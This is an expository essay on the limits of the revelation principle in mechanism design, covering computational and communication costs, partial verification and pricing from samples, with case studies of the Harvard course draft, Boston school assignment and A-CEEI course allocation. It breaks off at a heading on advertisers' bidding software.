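Most of the designs described so far work only if participants can't find their best lie. The revelation principle can also fail when everybody finds their best strategy, because its proof assumes that thinking and reporting take no effort or resources, that any type can imitate any other, and that the designer knows enough to play each participant's strategy for them. Whether better computing makes the principle hold depends on which assumption fails.

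### When thinking costs something

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes games in which each player chooses a program to play for them. A player's utility depends on what the program does and on the resources it uses. In one of these games, a player sees a long odd number and wins $2 for saying correctly whether it is prime. A wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining to answer brings $1. In standard game theory, the player should work out the answer, however long the number. But once the computation lowers the player's utility by more than the extra dollar raises it, the best choice is to decline. Players in this model know how much running each program would lower their utility and choose the best one, so a player who declines has not overlooked anything.

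Halpern and Pass use an example to show that the revelation principle fails in this model. Each of two players has a type that is a string of *n* bits, and the two strings are either identical or agree in at most *k* places, where *k* is much smaller than *n*. Each player gets 1 for guessing correctly whether the strings are identical, but only if they have sent fewer than *k* + 2 bits. A mediator can collect the first *k* + 1 bits from each player and announce whether they match. The announcement is always right, because different strings agree in at most *k* places and so differ somewhere in the first *k* + 1. With strings of 1,000 bits and a *k* of 9, ten bits from each player are enough. A truthful direct mechanism would require all 1,000, and a player who sent them would get nothing, so no mediator can make complete honest reports an equilibrium.

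A game may also have no equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that using a program that randomizes reduces a player's payoff more than using one that always makes the same move. A player who randomizes would then do better by always playing the move that beats the rival's most likely one, because this avoids the larger reduction. But if neither player randomizes, at least one of them would want to switch moves. The revelation principle starts from an equilibrium of some mechanism, so it does not apply to such a game.

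This approach is weak because it can explain almost anything. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that, for any strategies a program can carry out, some choice of costs makes those strategies dominant. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know are not the best because switching is too much trouble. Still, the appeal to costs is convincing only where somebody can say how large the costs are.

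### Bidders who have to work out their own values

*Mechanism Design and Deliberative Agents*, by Larson and Sandholm, studies a more specific difficulty, working out one's own preferences. A trucking company bidding for an extra delivery has to compare its best schedules with and without that delivery, and both are NP-hard to find. Its strategy therefore includes what to compute as well as what to bid. In a deliberation equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing either part.

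Larson and Sandholm found cases of strategic deliberation, where a bidder spends resources working out a rival's value, in each of the standard auctions they examined, including the first-price, second-price and ascending auctions. This example has the structure of their proof but different numbers. Two companies compete for a job in a second-price auction. The job is worth either 100 or 10 to the first company and either 50 or 5 to the second, with equal probability in each case. The first company can find out its value at almost no cost. The second company can't use the job without planning a route, which costs 6. It can also work out the first company's value for 1.

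The second company profits only if its own value is 50 and its rival's is 10, which happens a quarter of the time. It then pays 10 and gains 40.

| Second company's plan | Expected gain from the job | Expected computing cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute its own value | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Work out its rival's value, then its own only if the rival's is 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

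The second company therefore studies its rival first. It still has the usual incentive to bid honestly once it knows its own value, but its best plan now depends on its rival's value.

A revelation principle still holds formally. Larson and Sandholm define a bidder's type as everything it uses to determine its preferences, including its algorithms, its computing costs and the problem it has to solve. A program can then do all the computing for the bidders and charge them for it. Larson and Sandholm consider this unrealistic because bidders would have to describe their methods completely and the auctioneer would have to solve every bidder's planning problem.

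The charges raise a further difficulty, which they do not discuss. If the program charges each bidder according to its reported computing costs, a slow company can claim to be fast and pay less for the same work. Larson and Sandholm avoid this by assuming that everybody's computing costs are common knowledge, but rival companies seldom know each other's costs.

They therefore list what they would want from an auction instead:

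- The auctioneer does not solve the bidders' valuation problems.
- No bidder gains by working out somebody else's value.
- No bidder gains by acting in a way that would convince the others that its true value is impossible.
- Every bidder's actions can affect the outcome.

The fourth condition rules out dictatorships and pure lotteries, which meet the first three. The paper proves that no auction meets all four for every possible combination of bidders.

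In the example of the two companies, the second company learns nothing during a sealed-bid auction, so it has a reason to study its rival. An auctioneer could remove that reason by revealing information about the first company's value, as an ascending auction does when bidders can see who is still taking part. But the first company then has a reason to mislead. If the second company knows that the job is worth 10 to the first, it plans a route and wins half the time. The other half of the time, the first company wins and pays 5, so its expected gain is 2.5. If the first company can pass for one that values the job at 100, the second stays out, and the first gets the job for nothing and gains 10.

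This theorem requires only one bad case for each auction and doesn't show how common such cases are. Strategic deliberation isn't always harmful either. In the example, it reduces the second company's expected computing cost from 6 to 4, and the winner is the same as if that company had simply computed its own value. Larson and Sandholm suggest that an auctioneer might pay bidders who have low computing costs to act as experts for the others, or question bidders one at a time so that they compute only when it is likely to matter.

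More capable participants weaken this critique, but the effect depends on which of their costs fall. Bidders with unlimited resources would know their values and behave as the standard theory assumes. In the example, the second company prefers to study its rival first only if computing its own value costs more than twice as much as computing the rival's. If all its costs fall to a tenth, it still studies the rival first, but the advantage over computing its own value directly shrinks from 2 to 0.2. If tools for studying rivals improve faster than tools for planning routes, however, strategic deliberation becomes more attractive. Larson and Sandholm's experiments suggested that such deliberation tends to occur when bidders differ in their ability to compute.

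Some costs of this kind have little to do with computing. Larson and Sandholm's *Designing Auctions for Deliberative Agents* also describes a bidder who pays a fee for every query to a database of product reviews, and a faster computer does not lower that fee.

### When a complete report is too long

A bidder in a combinatorial auction may have a different value for every bundle. With 20 items there are more than a million bundles, and with 40 more than a trillion. Conitzer and Sandholm's 2004 paper shows that a mechanism with several steps can reduce the communication required from exponential to linear in the size of the problem.

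Suppose a factory sells a machine with 20 optional parts, and the cost of each combination depends on how the parts fit together. If the factory and a customer must both report in a single step, the factory has to list the costs of more than a million combinations. If the customer goes first, they can identify the combination they want with 20 yes-or-no answers, and the factory then reports only the cost of that combination.

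Segal gives a small example in which two bidders want an object and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Complete reports take two bits each, or four in total, but two bits in total are enough to give the object to a bidder with the highest value. The first bidder says only whether their value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). The second bidder then takes the object or leaves it to the first. After "low", the second bidder takes it unless their own value is 0, and after "high", only if their own value is 3.

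Segal assumes in this case that bidders follow their instructions. Selfish bidders need payments to do so, and those may require more communication. A second bidder who wants the object can pay 0.5 after "low" and 2.5 after "high", which needs no further messages. The first bidder's price does require more communication if losers pay nothing, the auctioneer never pays the bidders, and honest bidders never lose money. If the second bidder's value is 0, the first bidder wins whatever they say, so they must get the object free, since their own value may also be 0. If the second bidder's value is 1 or 2, the first bidder wins only by saying "high", and the price must lie between 1 and 2. At a lower price, a first bidder with a value of 1 would say "high", and at a higher price, one with a value of 2 would say "low". The auctioneer therefore needs a third bit to find out which case applies.

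In 2009 Fadel and Segal asked how much extra communication incentives can require. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, proved that the increase can be exponential, the largest possible, even with two participants. Their result holds even for a fairly weak kind of honesty, ex post equilibrium, in which following the instructions is best for each participant whatever the others' types, provided the others follow them too.

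The example has two participants, Alice and Bob. Alice's type consists of a position *i* between 1 and *n* and one of four sets of preferences. Bob's type is a string of *n* bits, and he doesn't care about the outcome. The outcome should be either *i* or *i* + 1, depending on Alice's preferences and on the bit at position *i* in Bob's string. If both are honest, Alice can send her type and Bob can reply with one bit, which takes 23 bits in total for a string of a million bits.

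Payments that keep Alice honest must depend on every bit of Bob's string. If his bit at position *i* is 1, Alice must receive about 2 to the power *i* more for outcome *i* than for outcome *i* + 1, and if the bit is 0, she must receive about the same for both. With a string of 1, 0, 1, the differences are about 2, 0 and 8, so she must receive about 10 more for the first outcome than for the last. Every string leads to a different total, so the payments encode the whole string. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that finding the outcome and the payments together takes on the order of *n* bits, or about a million instead of 23.

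No real mechanism could use payments of 2 to the power of a million, so this example alone is weak evidence about practice. But according to Rubinstein and colleagues, Dobzinski and Ron independently found an exponential gap that doesn't depend on such precise payments, although it requires a third participant.

The communication required can grow exponentially again if following the instructions must be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best however strangely the others behave. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák, 2022) illustrates the difference with a second-price auction in which bidders announce their bids one after another. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the first bidder, and a rival plans to bid 9 if the first bid is exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. An honest bid then gains 1, while a bid of 11 gains 10. Honesty is still best against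 honest rivals, but it is no longer a dominant strategy. A rival could plausibly bid 9 just to raise the winner's price, because a bidder who can see that they won't win loses nothing by doing so.

Simultaneous sealed bids solve this problem, but bidders must then send all their information at once. Dobzinski and colleagues show that this requires much more communication even in standard auctions. Suppose two bidders compete for *m* identical items, and each additional item is worth less to a bidder than the one before. An auction with an ex post equilibrium can find the best allocation using a number of bits that grows no faster than some fixed power of log *m*. An auction with dominant strategies needs at least on the order of *m* log *m* bits. For a million items, log *m* is about 20 and *m* log *m* is about 20 million.

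Much of this difference comes from requiring the best possible allocation. For identical items of this kind, Dobzinski and colleagues also describe a mechanism with dominant strategies that gets within any chosen percentage of the maximum welfare and needs little communication. They have no comparable mechanism for bidders with arbitrary values for bundles of different items. For such bidders, a deterministic mechanism with dominant strategies and a manageable amount of communication can guarantee little more than 1/*m* of the maximum welfare, while a randomized one can guarantee on the order of 1/√*m*.

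This critique still applies when participants compute faster. Each item added to an auction doubles the number of bundles to value, so a bidder who can send twice as many values can handle only one more item. A clever bidder might describe its values with a short formula, but most ways of assigning values to bundles have no short description, and the lower bounds apply to all of them. Capability can still help, because a designer who knows that participants will play sensibly can more safely rely on an ex post equilibrium and avoid the additional burden of dominant strategies.

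### When some lies are impossible

Green and Laffont (1986) studied partial verification, where each type can imitate only certain others. In a standard example, people can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who is unemployed and deeply in debt, and who generally cannot pass for a wealthy person with a secure career.

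Their example of why the principle fails has three types of participant. Suppose loan applicants are weak, adequate or strong, and each can look one grade better than they are. The lender wants to accept the adequate and strong ones. If it accepts only applicants who look strong, adequate applicants exaggerate and get the loan, while weak ones can't exaggerate enough. If the lender instead lets adequate applicants get the loan by being honest, weak applicants can pass for adequate and get it too.

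Suppose the three types are equally common, and the lender gains 1 from each suitable applicant it accepts and loses 1 from each unsuitable one. With the mechanism that relies on exaggeration, the lender gains an average of 2/3 per applicant. In a truthful mechanism, weak applicants must have at least as good a chance of acceptance as adequate ones, and adequate ones at least as good a chance as strong ones. The lender then does best by accepting everybody, for an average gain of 1/3. Glazer and Rubinstein's rules that require an exaggerated answer work for the same reason.

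The program from the revelation principle's proof would exaggerate on behalf of adequate applicants. Weak applicants could then claim to be adequate and have the program exaggerate further for them. This does harm only because they couldn't have exaggerated that far themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that Kephart and Conitzer turned this observation into an exact condition. When the only limit is on which types can imitate which, the principle holds if and only if possible lies are transitive, meaning that if one type can imitate a second, and the second can imitate a third, the first can also imitate the third. Arrival times meet this condition. If someone who arrived at noon can claim to have arrived at one, and someone who arrived at one can claim two, then the person who arrived at noon can also claim two.

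When the condition fails, a better mechanism may exist, but the designer may be unable to find it. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and identical preferences across types. With identical preferences, a fast algorithm can find the best mechanism if the designer considers only truthful ones without randomization. So the principle also makes the designer's search manageable, and a designer who abandons it may end up with a worse mechanism.

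### When lies are possible but expensive

The loan example works much the same way if imitation costs money. Suppose a loan is worth 2 to every applicant, looking one grade better costs 1, and looking two grades better costs 3. If the lender accepts only applicants who look strong, adequate ones pay 1 and are still better off, while weak ones would have to pay 3 and don't apply. If the program exaggerates for adequate applicants, weak ones pay only 1 to look adequate and get the loan. If looking strong cost weak applicants no more than looking adequate, the program wouldn't change who gets a loan, because weak applicants would also have got one under the original rules. Even when the original rules keep weak applicants out, adequate ones must spend 1 on looking strong to convey information the lender would rather have learned honestly.

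The effort of computing a manipulation can likewise be counted against the gain from it. Halpern and Pass point out that a designer can publish a recommended strategy, for example on a web page, so that following it takes no effort while any other strategy takes work. If nobody could gain more than a small amount by departing from the recommendation, and the effort of departing outweighs that amount, following it is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

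In the committee example, an indifferent chair therefore does best by being honest if finding a friendless committee would take more effort than the lie is worth. On this reading, Conitzer and Sandholm's mechanism is truthful for that chair, and it does better than the standard truthful mechanism because it doesn't guard against a lie that isn't worth finding.

Kephart and Conitzer's condition suggests when a designer can still limit the search to honest mechanisms, although they did not develop it for this purpose. Suppose participants can find any lie that a fast program could compute from a description of their type. Two fast computations in a row are still fast, so possible lies are transitive. The designer then loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which participants can find no profitable lie. But if each participant has a fixed budget, such as an hour of computing, possible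 lies may not be transitive. Getting from one type to a second may take an hour, and getting from the second to a third another hour, while getting from the first to the third takes two. The principle can then fail as it does for the loan applicants.

Unlike forged evidence, a computed lie can be reused. Each loan applicant must pay for their own forgery, but later chairs can reuse a committee that an earlier one found. A designer who treats the computation needed to lie as a deterrent therefore has to consider how much computation the most efficient search by anyone would take, and whether the result would spread.

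The critique of the revelation principle weakens as participants become more capable if the obstacle to lying is computation, or if better tools make forgery easier. The critique still holds if lies are limited by facts that others can check, such as who was present at noon. Removing the obstacle to lying does not help the designer. If every loan applicant learned to look two grades better, possible lies would become transitive and the revelation principle would hold again, but the lender's best result would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

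### When the designer knows less than the participants

As in the first-price auction, the program in the proof often works only if the designer knows the distribution of types. A designer who doesn't know it can still look for a mechanism that does reasonably well under any distribution.

In 2018 Feng and Hartline introduced the revelation gap to measure what such a designer loses by insisting on truthfulness. It compares the best guarantee a truthful mechanism can give with the best any mechanism can give. They found a gap for social welfare in a setting where the best mechanism, whatever the distribution, is an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids.

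Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, found a revelation gap for revenue. In their model, a seller has one item and one potential buyer. The buyer knows their own value and the distribution it came from. The seller knows neither, but has seen a single sample, which is another value drawn from the same distribution. The buyer doesn't know what the sample was.

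A truthful seller can only set a price based on the sample, such as three quarters of it. The alternative is what Feng and colleagues call the sample-bid mechanism. The buyer submits a bid *b*, which the seller compares with the sample *s*. The buyer gets the item if *b* is higher than *s*, but in either case pays

*α* × min(*b*, *s*),

where *α* is a number that the seller announces in advance.

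The following calculation, which is not from the paper, assumes that values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and that *α* is 0.8. A buyer who bids $100 is sure to win and pays 0.8 times the sample, or $40 on average. A buyer who bids 0 pays nothing and gets nothing. Bids in between are never better, because each extra dollar raises the chance of winning by the same amount but adds less and less to the expected payment. Buyers who value the item at more than $40 therefore bid $100, and everybody else bids 0. Hardly anybody bids their true value, but the result is the same as if the seller had set a price of $40.

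The seller earns $24 on average, because 60% of buyers pay an average of $40. A seller who knew the distribution would charge $50 and earn $25. With only the sample, a seller using a truthful mechanism does best by charging three quarters of the sample, but earns only $18.75 because the price is often far too high or too low. If values ran from $0 to $1,000 instead, the average payment would be $400 under the same rules. The seller benefits because buyers use their knowledge of the distribution, which the seller lacks, to decide how to bid.

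Feng and colleagues measure a mechanism by dividing a fully informed seller's revenue by the mechanism's revenue, under the least favourable distribution in a class. A ratio of 1 would be perfect. They consider regular distributions, a standard class in auction theory, and a narrower class with a monotone hazard rate, in which very high values are rarer. The even distribution of values above belongs to both classes.

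| Mechanisms | Ratio for regular distributions | Ratio for a monotone hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best truthful mechanism | 1.957 to 1.996 | 1.543 to 1.575 |
| Sample-bid mechanism | At most 1.835 | At most 1.296 |
| Any mechanism | At least 1.073 | At least 1.073 |

Among truthful mechanisms whose prices rise in proportion when all values do, a common restriction in this field, none can guarantee more than about 51% of the informed seller's revenue for regular distributions. The sample-bid mechanism guarantees at least 54%. For the narrower class, these bounds are about 65% and 77%.

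A seller could also ask the buyer to report the distribution along with the value, and use a program to work out the best bid. This would restore the revelation principle, much as Hammond's version does by counting a participant's model of the game as part of their type. But the buyer would have to describe a whole distribution instead of naming one number. The gap that Feng and colleagues found is therefore between simple mechanisms that collect different information, and it matters when the seller can't collect all of it.

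No mechanism can perform perfectly in this setting. If the distribution has only one possible value, the buyer knows the seller's sample and can imitate a buyer from another distribution who would pay less. Feng and colleagues use this argument to derive the limit of 1.073. The limit disappears with several buyers because the seller can ask them about one another, but Feng and colleagues describe the mechanisms that do this as complicated and arguably impractical.

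Sellers who run the same auction many times can learn the distribution of bidders' values from past bids. Hartline and Taggart (2018), in *Non-revelation Mechanism Design*, design mechanisms that use past bids in markets like online advertising, where winners usually pay what they bid. In theory, a designer can convert the best truthful mechanism into one where winners pay their bids, but this requires detailed knowledge of every group of bidders. Hartline and Taggart instead rank each bidder against others from the same group in other rounds. Within a group, bidders with higher values bid more, so the ranking is the same as if everyone had bid their true value. The seller only needs certain averages, which it can estimate from earlier bids. With *n* groups and *T* rounds, the share of welfare or revenue lost is at most on the order of the cube root of *n*/*T*, so halving this bound requires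 eight times as many rounds.

This critique, unlike the others, is stronger when participants are better at calculating their best bids. The sample-bid mechanism's guarantee assumes that buyers know the distribution and respond to it correctly, whereas a truthful price requires neither. In the example, a buyer who values the item at $70 but is afraid of paying for nothing might bid 0, and the seller would lose the sale. If all buyers bid honestly, the seller would earn about $26.70, more than it would from expert buyers. But buyers who value the item at less than about $57 would lose money on average and have good reason to stop taking part.

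However, greater capability hurts the seller if it lets buyers discover the sample. A buyer who knew the sample would bid slightly more than it whenever the item was worth more than 0.8 times the sample, and otherwise bid 0. The mechanism would then act as a price of 0.8 times the sample, and the seller would earn about $18.70, slightly less than with the best truthful price.

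## What happened to manipulable mechanisms in use

Schools, universities and advertising companies have run manipulable mechanisms for years, with participants who had good reasons to look for profitable lies. Their record shows how people behave when lying is profitable, and who is harmed. It doesn't test the constructions described so far, because nobody designed these mechanisms to make lying hard.

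### Harvard's course draft

Since the mid-1990s, Harvard Business School has used a draft to give about 900 second-year students some 9,000 places in elective courses each year. Students rank the courses, and a computer puts the students in random order. It gives each student in turn their highest-ranked course that still has a place, and reverses the order after each round. Each student can get up to ten courses. Budish and Cantillon (2012), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, found that students could and did manipulate the draft, and that this made them worse off on the whole.

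A small example, adapted from theirs, has three students who take two courses each. There are four courses with two places each.

| Student | True ranking | Courses if everybody is honest | Courses if Ben ranks *A* first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | *A*, *B*, *C*, *D* | *A* and *B* | *A* and *B* (2/3), or *B* and *C* (1/3) |
| Ben | *B*, *A*, *C*, *D* | *B* and *C* | *A* and *B* (2/3), or *B* and *C* (1/3) |
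| Cleo | *A*, *C*, *D*, *B* | *A* and *C* | *A* and *C* (2/3), or *C* and *D* (1/3) |

If Ben is honest, he uses his first pick on *B*, which he could also have had in the second round, and by then *A* is full. If he ranks *A* first, he gets both of his favourites unless he is last in the order, in which case he gets the same courses as if he had been honest. His strategy makes Ana and Cleo worse off, because each now misses *A* a third of the time.

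This kind of lie requires almost no calculation. In the discussion-paper version of the article, Budish and Cantillon (2010) prove that students do at least as well as with an honest ranking if they take their ten favourite courses and move those that fill up ahead of those that don't. The proof assumes a market so large that no single student affects when a course fills up. Students therefore only need to know which courses are popular. The school told them by holding a trial run in May, publishing the enrolments, and putting an asterisk next to a full course for each time it was oversubscribed.

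Researchers usually see only the preferences people report to the mechanism, but in early May the school had also asked students to name their five favourite courses in a survey that didn't affect their places. Budish and Cantillon compared 456 of these answers with the rankings students submitted in July 2005, which did count. Of the 12 courses that were at least twice oversubscribed in the trial run, seven were in higher demand in July than in the survey, and none were in lower demand. Of the 47 courses that hadn't filled up, demand was lower for 26 and higher for none.

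Students probably did not just change their minds between May and July. When Budish and Cantillon asked for true preferences again in January, demand differed from the May survey for only 16% of courses, compared with 49% in July. The January survey had only 163 respondents, which makes differences harder to detect, but the July changes also followed popularity much more closely. About four in five students submitted rankings consistent with the best response to what other students were doing.

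Budish and Cantillon then simulated the draft with honest rankings, the draft with the rankings that students submitted, and random serial dictatorship. Under random serial dictatorship, which is strategyproof, students also choose in random order, but each picks all ten courses at once. The figures below are from the web appendix to the published article (2011).

| | Draft, honest rankings | Draft, submitted rankings | Random serial dictatorship |
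|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 82.2% | 63.3% | 49.0% |
| Average rank of a student's ten courses (5.5 is the best possible) | 7.66 | 7.99 | 8.74 |
| Students who get all ten of their favourites | 1.5% | 2.2% | 29.7% |

Lying hurt more students than it helped because nobody can exaggerate their liking for a course they already rank first. Students whose favourites were unpopular could move popular courses up their lists, which made those courses fill sooner, and the students who really liked them had no way to respond. According to the 2010 version, the two most popular courses were the true first choice of 50% of students but the submitted first choice of 68%, so about a quarter of their places went to people who preferred something else.

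Some lies also backfired, because a student who moves a popular course up may miss a course they like better. Two students can then each hold a course that the other wants. In the 2010 version of their paper, Budish and Cantillon found mutually beneficial swaps involving 15% of all places, or 6% under stricter assumptions about which swaps students wanted.

### Why the draft still beat the strategyproof rule

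Random serial dictatorship does badly because students who pick early take their ninth and tenth choices before others have made their first. Budish and Cantillon call this callousness. Suppose there are four courses with one place each, two students take two courses each, and every ranking is equally likely. If one student picks both courses first, the other gets their favourite half the time, so on average 75% of students get their favourite. If the first student instead picks one course, the other picks two, and the first then takes the last one, the average is 87.5%.

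The difference grows with the number of courses per student. With many students whose preferences are independent, the share who get their favourite course approaches 50% under serial dictatorship and 1 − 1/(2*m*) under a draft in which students choose honestly, where *m* is the number of courses each student takes. For ten courses, the draft's limit is 95%. The draft's advantage doesn't depend on students disliking risk, because under serial dictatorship a lucky student gains little from a tenth choice, while an unlucky student who wanted that course may lose a great deal.

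Harvard's draft therefore did better than serial dictatorship, the strategyproof alternative, even though most students manipulated the draft. Students were better off on average even when lies succeeded, so the school didn't need the estimate of how many lies would succeed that the break-even rule requires.

But the rival was weak. Earlier theorems show that any strategyproof rule for such problems that never leaves beneficial swaps is essentially a dictatorship. Those theorems don't cover rules that are truthful in a weaker sense, and Budish and Cantillon designed one. In their "proxy draft", students report their preferences, and the computer draws the order and then plays the draft as well as possible for each student. No student can gain by lying if the market is so large that one student doesn't affect when courses fill up.

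This is nearly the program from the proof of the revelation principle, but it improves on that program by choosing the rankings after the draw. Students in the real draft have to submit theirs before they know their place in the order. Because the computer uses the actual order, it never tries for a popular course that is already full, so it leaves no beneficial swaps. To find the right rankings, it runs the draft with students' true preferences, records when each course fills up, and computes each student's best ranking given those times. It then reruns the draft with the new rankings, repeating the process until the times stop changing.

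In simulations with the Harvard data that assumed students were risk-neutral and cared only about the average rank of their courses, 60% of students did better under the proxy draft than under the real one, and 39% did worse. The real draft would have done better than the proxy draft if students had ranked courses honestly, but they have no reason to do so. The Harvard case is therefore good evidence against insisting on strategyproofness, but much weaker evidence against truthful mechanisms in general.

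### Boston's school places

Harvard's students were a fairly uniform group with the same information, but parents choosing a public school differ far more in how well they understand the rules. Under the mechanism Boston used until 2005, families ranked schools, and each school first considered only the children who had ranked it first. It admitted them in order of priority, based on factors such as where they lived, and these admissions were final. Any places left went to children who had ranked the school second, then third, and so on.

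A family that ranked an oversubscribed school first could therefore lose its second choice too, because the second school might already be full. Some parents knew this, and in *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) quote a parents' group that advised choosing a less popular school as a "safe" second choice. Districts in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Denver, Miami, Minneapolis and elsewhere used the same mechanism.

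In an example not taken from Pathak and Sönmez, three children, Dana, Eli and Finn, all prefer Elm School to Oak School and Oak to Pine, and each school has one place. Finn has the highest priority at Elm and Dana has the highest at Oak. Dana's parents rank the schools honestly. Eli's parents see that Eli can't get into Elm, so they rank Oak first.

| Child | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
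|---|---|---|
| Dana (honest) | Pine | Oak |
| Eli (strategic) | Oak | Pine |
| Finn | Elm | Elm |

Under deferred acceptance, which Boston adopted in 2005, schools admit children only provisionally. When Elm rejects Dana, she applies to Oak and displaces Eli because she has higher priority. Ranking a school lower never reduces a child's priority there, and ranking schools truthfully is a dominant strategy for families. Under the old rules, Dana's priority at Oak didn't help her because her parents hadn't ranked it first.

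Pathak and Sönmez prove that this happens generally. They assume that some families report their preferences honestly and the rest, the strategic families, choose their best response. The equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are then the stable assignments in a market where honest families have lost priority to strategic ones. In the equilibrium that is best for all strategic families, each of them does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. Strategic families therefore had a reason to defend the old mechanism.

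Boston's superintendent argued for the change partly because it would "level the playing field". In 2007 England banned a similar system, "first preference first", and in 2009 Chicago abandoned its mechanism partway through an admissions round.

### Lotteries complicate the comparison

Pathak and Sönmez's result relies on strict priorities that everybody knows. In practice, many children share the same priority, and a lottery decides between them. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, show that in large random markets of this kind, many honest families and many strategic ones may prefer the Boston mechanism, while many others of both kinds prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups even benefit from being honest if others know that they are.

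An example with three children shows why. Suppose Dana, Eli and Finn rank the schools as before, but no child has priority at any school. Dana's parents are honest and value Elm at 10, Oak at 1 and Pine at 0. The other two families are strategic and value the schools at 10, 9 and 0.

Under deferred acceptance with a lottery, each child is equally likely to get each school, so Dana expects 3.7 and Eli and Finn expect 6.3 each. In one equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, Finn's parents rank Oak first and get it for certain, while Eli's parents compete with Dana's for Elm. Finn then gets 9, and Dana and Eli expect 5 each. Dana does better than under deferred acceptance even though her parents report their preferences honestly, and Eli does worse even though his parents misreport theirs.

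Dana gains because the Boston mechanism makes families give something up to ask for a popular school, so those who care most about it face less competition. Deferred acceptance does not account for how strongly families prefer a school. The common objection that manipulable school choice harms naive families is therefore sound where priorities decide most admissions, but much less certain where a lottery decides them.

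### Which lies people notice

Troyan and Morrill's theory of non-obvious manipulability predicts that people will find only obvious lies, which have a better best case or a better worst case than telling the truth. *Willy Wonka Mechanisms* reports that the Boston mechanism is obviously manipulable, since a student can secure a place at their second choice by misreporting. By contrast, a hospital that tries to manipulate deferred acceptance may end up with a doctor it doesn't want.

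In the version of the example with priorities, Dana's parents have an obvious lie. Ranking Oak first guarantees her a place there, while an honest ranking can leave her at Pine. Eli's lie isn't obvious. Whether his parents rank Oak first and Elm second or rank honestly, he gets Elm at best and Pine at worst, depending on what the other families report. Yet Eli's parents lie and Dana's don't. The theory classifies lies and leaves out this kind of inequality between families, which was the problem in Boston.

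The test also misses lies that people find. In the draft example, Ben gains by ranking *A* first, but this isn't an obvious manipulation. His best possible outcome is *A* and *B* whether or not he lies. If he comes first in the order and the others fill *B* and *C* before his next turn, the lie leaves him with *A* and *D*, which is worse than any outcome he could get by being honest. Harvard's students made such moves anyway because they had learned from the trial run what others would ask for. The theory covers every report that others could make, so it doesn't account for information about which reports are likely.

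A designer could therefore use the test to rule out the worst mechanisms, but passing it gives little protection against manipulation once participants can see past results or talk to each other.

### A computer search for manipulations

Budish used the lessons from Harvard to design another way to allocate courses, called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, or A-CEEI. Students report their preferences over whole schedules and receive nearly equal budgets of artificial money. A computer then looks for prices at which every student gets the best schedule they can afford and demand roughly matches the number of places. The small differences between budgets break ties. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Fake Money Is Better than Real Money at Feeding the Hungry*, the mechanism is approximately efficient and strategyproof in large markets. Budish and Cantillon report that it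 did better than both the draft and serial dictatorship on the Harvard data.

The large-market claim rests on the idea that one student among many has almost no effect on prices. Someone who can't affect prices does best to describe their preferences truthfully and let the computer shop for them. Formally, A-CEEI is "envy-free but for tie-breaking", which means students envy only those ahead of them in the tie-break. This property implies that the gain from lying vanishes as the market grows, but it doesn't establish how large a market must be for the gain to be negligible.

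For years this was hard to check on real data. Computing even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means a solution always exists but probably no algorithm finds it quickly in every case. CourseMatch, a system that universities use to run the mechanism, had to solve billions of optimization problems to find one allocation, according to *Scalable Fair Division for 'At Most One' Preferences* (2019).

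To test whether a lie helps a student, a researcher changes that student's report, reruns the whole mechanism, and judges the new schedule by the student's original preferences. Since chance affects the budgets, each comparison needs many runs. Testing 20 lies for each of 100 students with 50 draws takes 100,000 runs, which is more than 11 years of computing at an hour per run, or a little more than a day at a second per run.

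In *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm several orders of magnitude faster than the previous best. Its speed let them search real course-allocation data for lies that would benefit a student, and they found simple ones in a mechanism that economists had considered safe from manipulation in large markets.

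A student can gain by changing her report even when the change barely affects prices, if it affects the budgets. The computer adjusts budgets slightly to make the market clear, and the best adjustment depends on what students say they want. The following example, which isn't from the paper, is much smaller than any real market and lets the computer choose freely who gets the larger budget.

Courses *A* and *B* have one place each. Gina wants both or nothing. Hugo values both together at 10, *A* alone at 9 and *B* alone at 0. One of them gets a budget of 102 and the other 100. The market clears if everyone gets the courses they want and can afford, and any unsold place has a price of zero.

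If both are honest, the computer can set a price of 101 for *A* and 0 for *B*. Whoever has a budget of 102 buys both, and the other buys nothing. The market clears no matter who has the larger budget, so a coin toss decides who buys both, and Hugo expects 5.

Suppose Hugo instead claims that he wants only one course, preferably *A*. If Gina has the larger budget, no prices clear the market. For her to buy both courses, their prices must total at most 102, but Hugo can then afford at least one of them. If she can't afford both, Hugo takes one course and the other stays unsold at a price above zero. If Hugo has the larger budget, the old prices clear the market. He buys *A*, Gina can't afford the pair, and *B* is left over at a price of zero. A computer searching for a market that clears therefore gives Hugo the larger budget, and he gets 9 for certain.

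Budish and colleagues repaired the mechanism at the step where the computer adjusts budgets. They defined a stricter no-envy condition, which they call "contested", and added it as a constraint to the program that chooses the adjustments. The algorithm remained very fast, and when they repeated the search, they found considerably less room for manipulation.

A search of this kind can prove that a mechanism is manipulable but not that it is safe, since a lie the program never tried may still work. The university can also test lies against everybody's reports, while a student has to guess what others want, but this advantage may not last. Course preferences change slowly, so someone with a few years of past data and the same algorithm could make good guesses. The large-market theorem did not show this risk, because it describes what happens as the market grows without limit, and real markets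 are finite.

### Advertisers with bidding software

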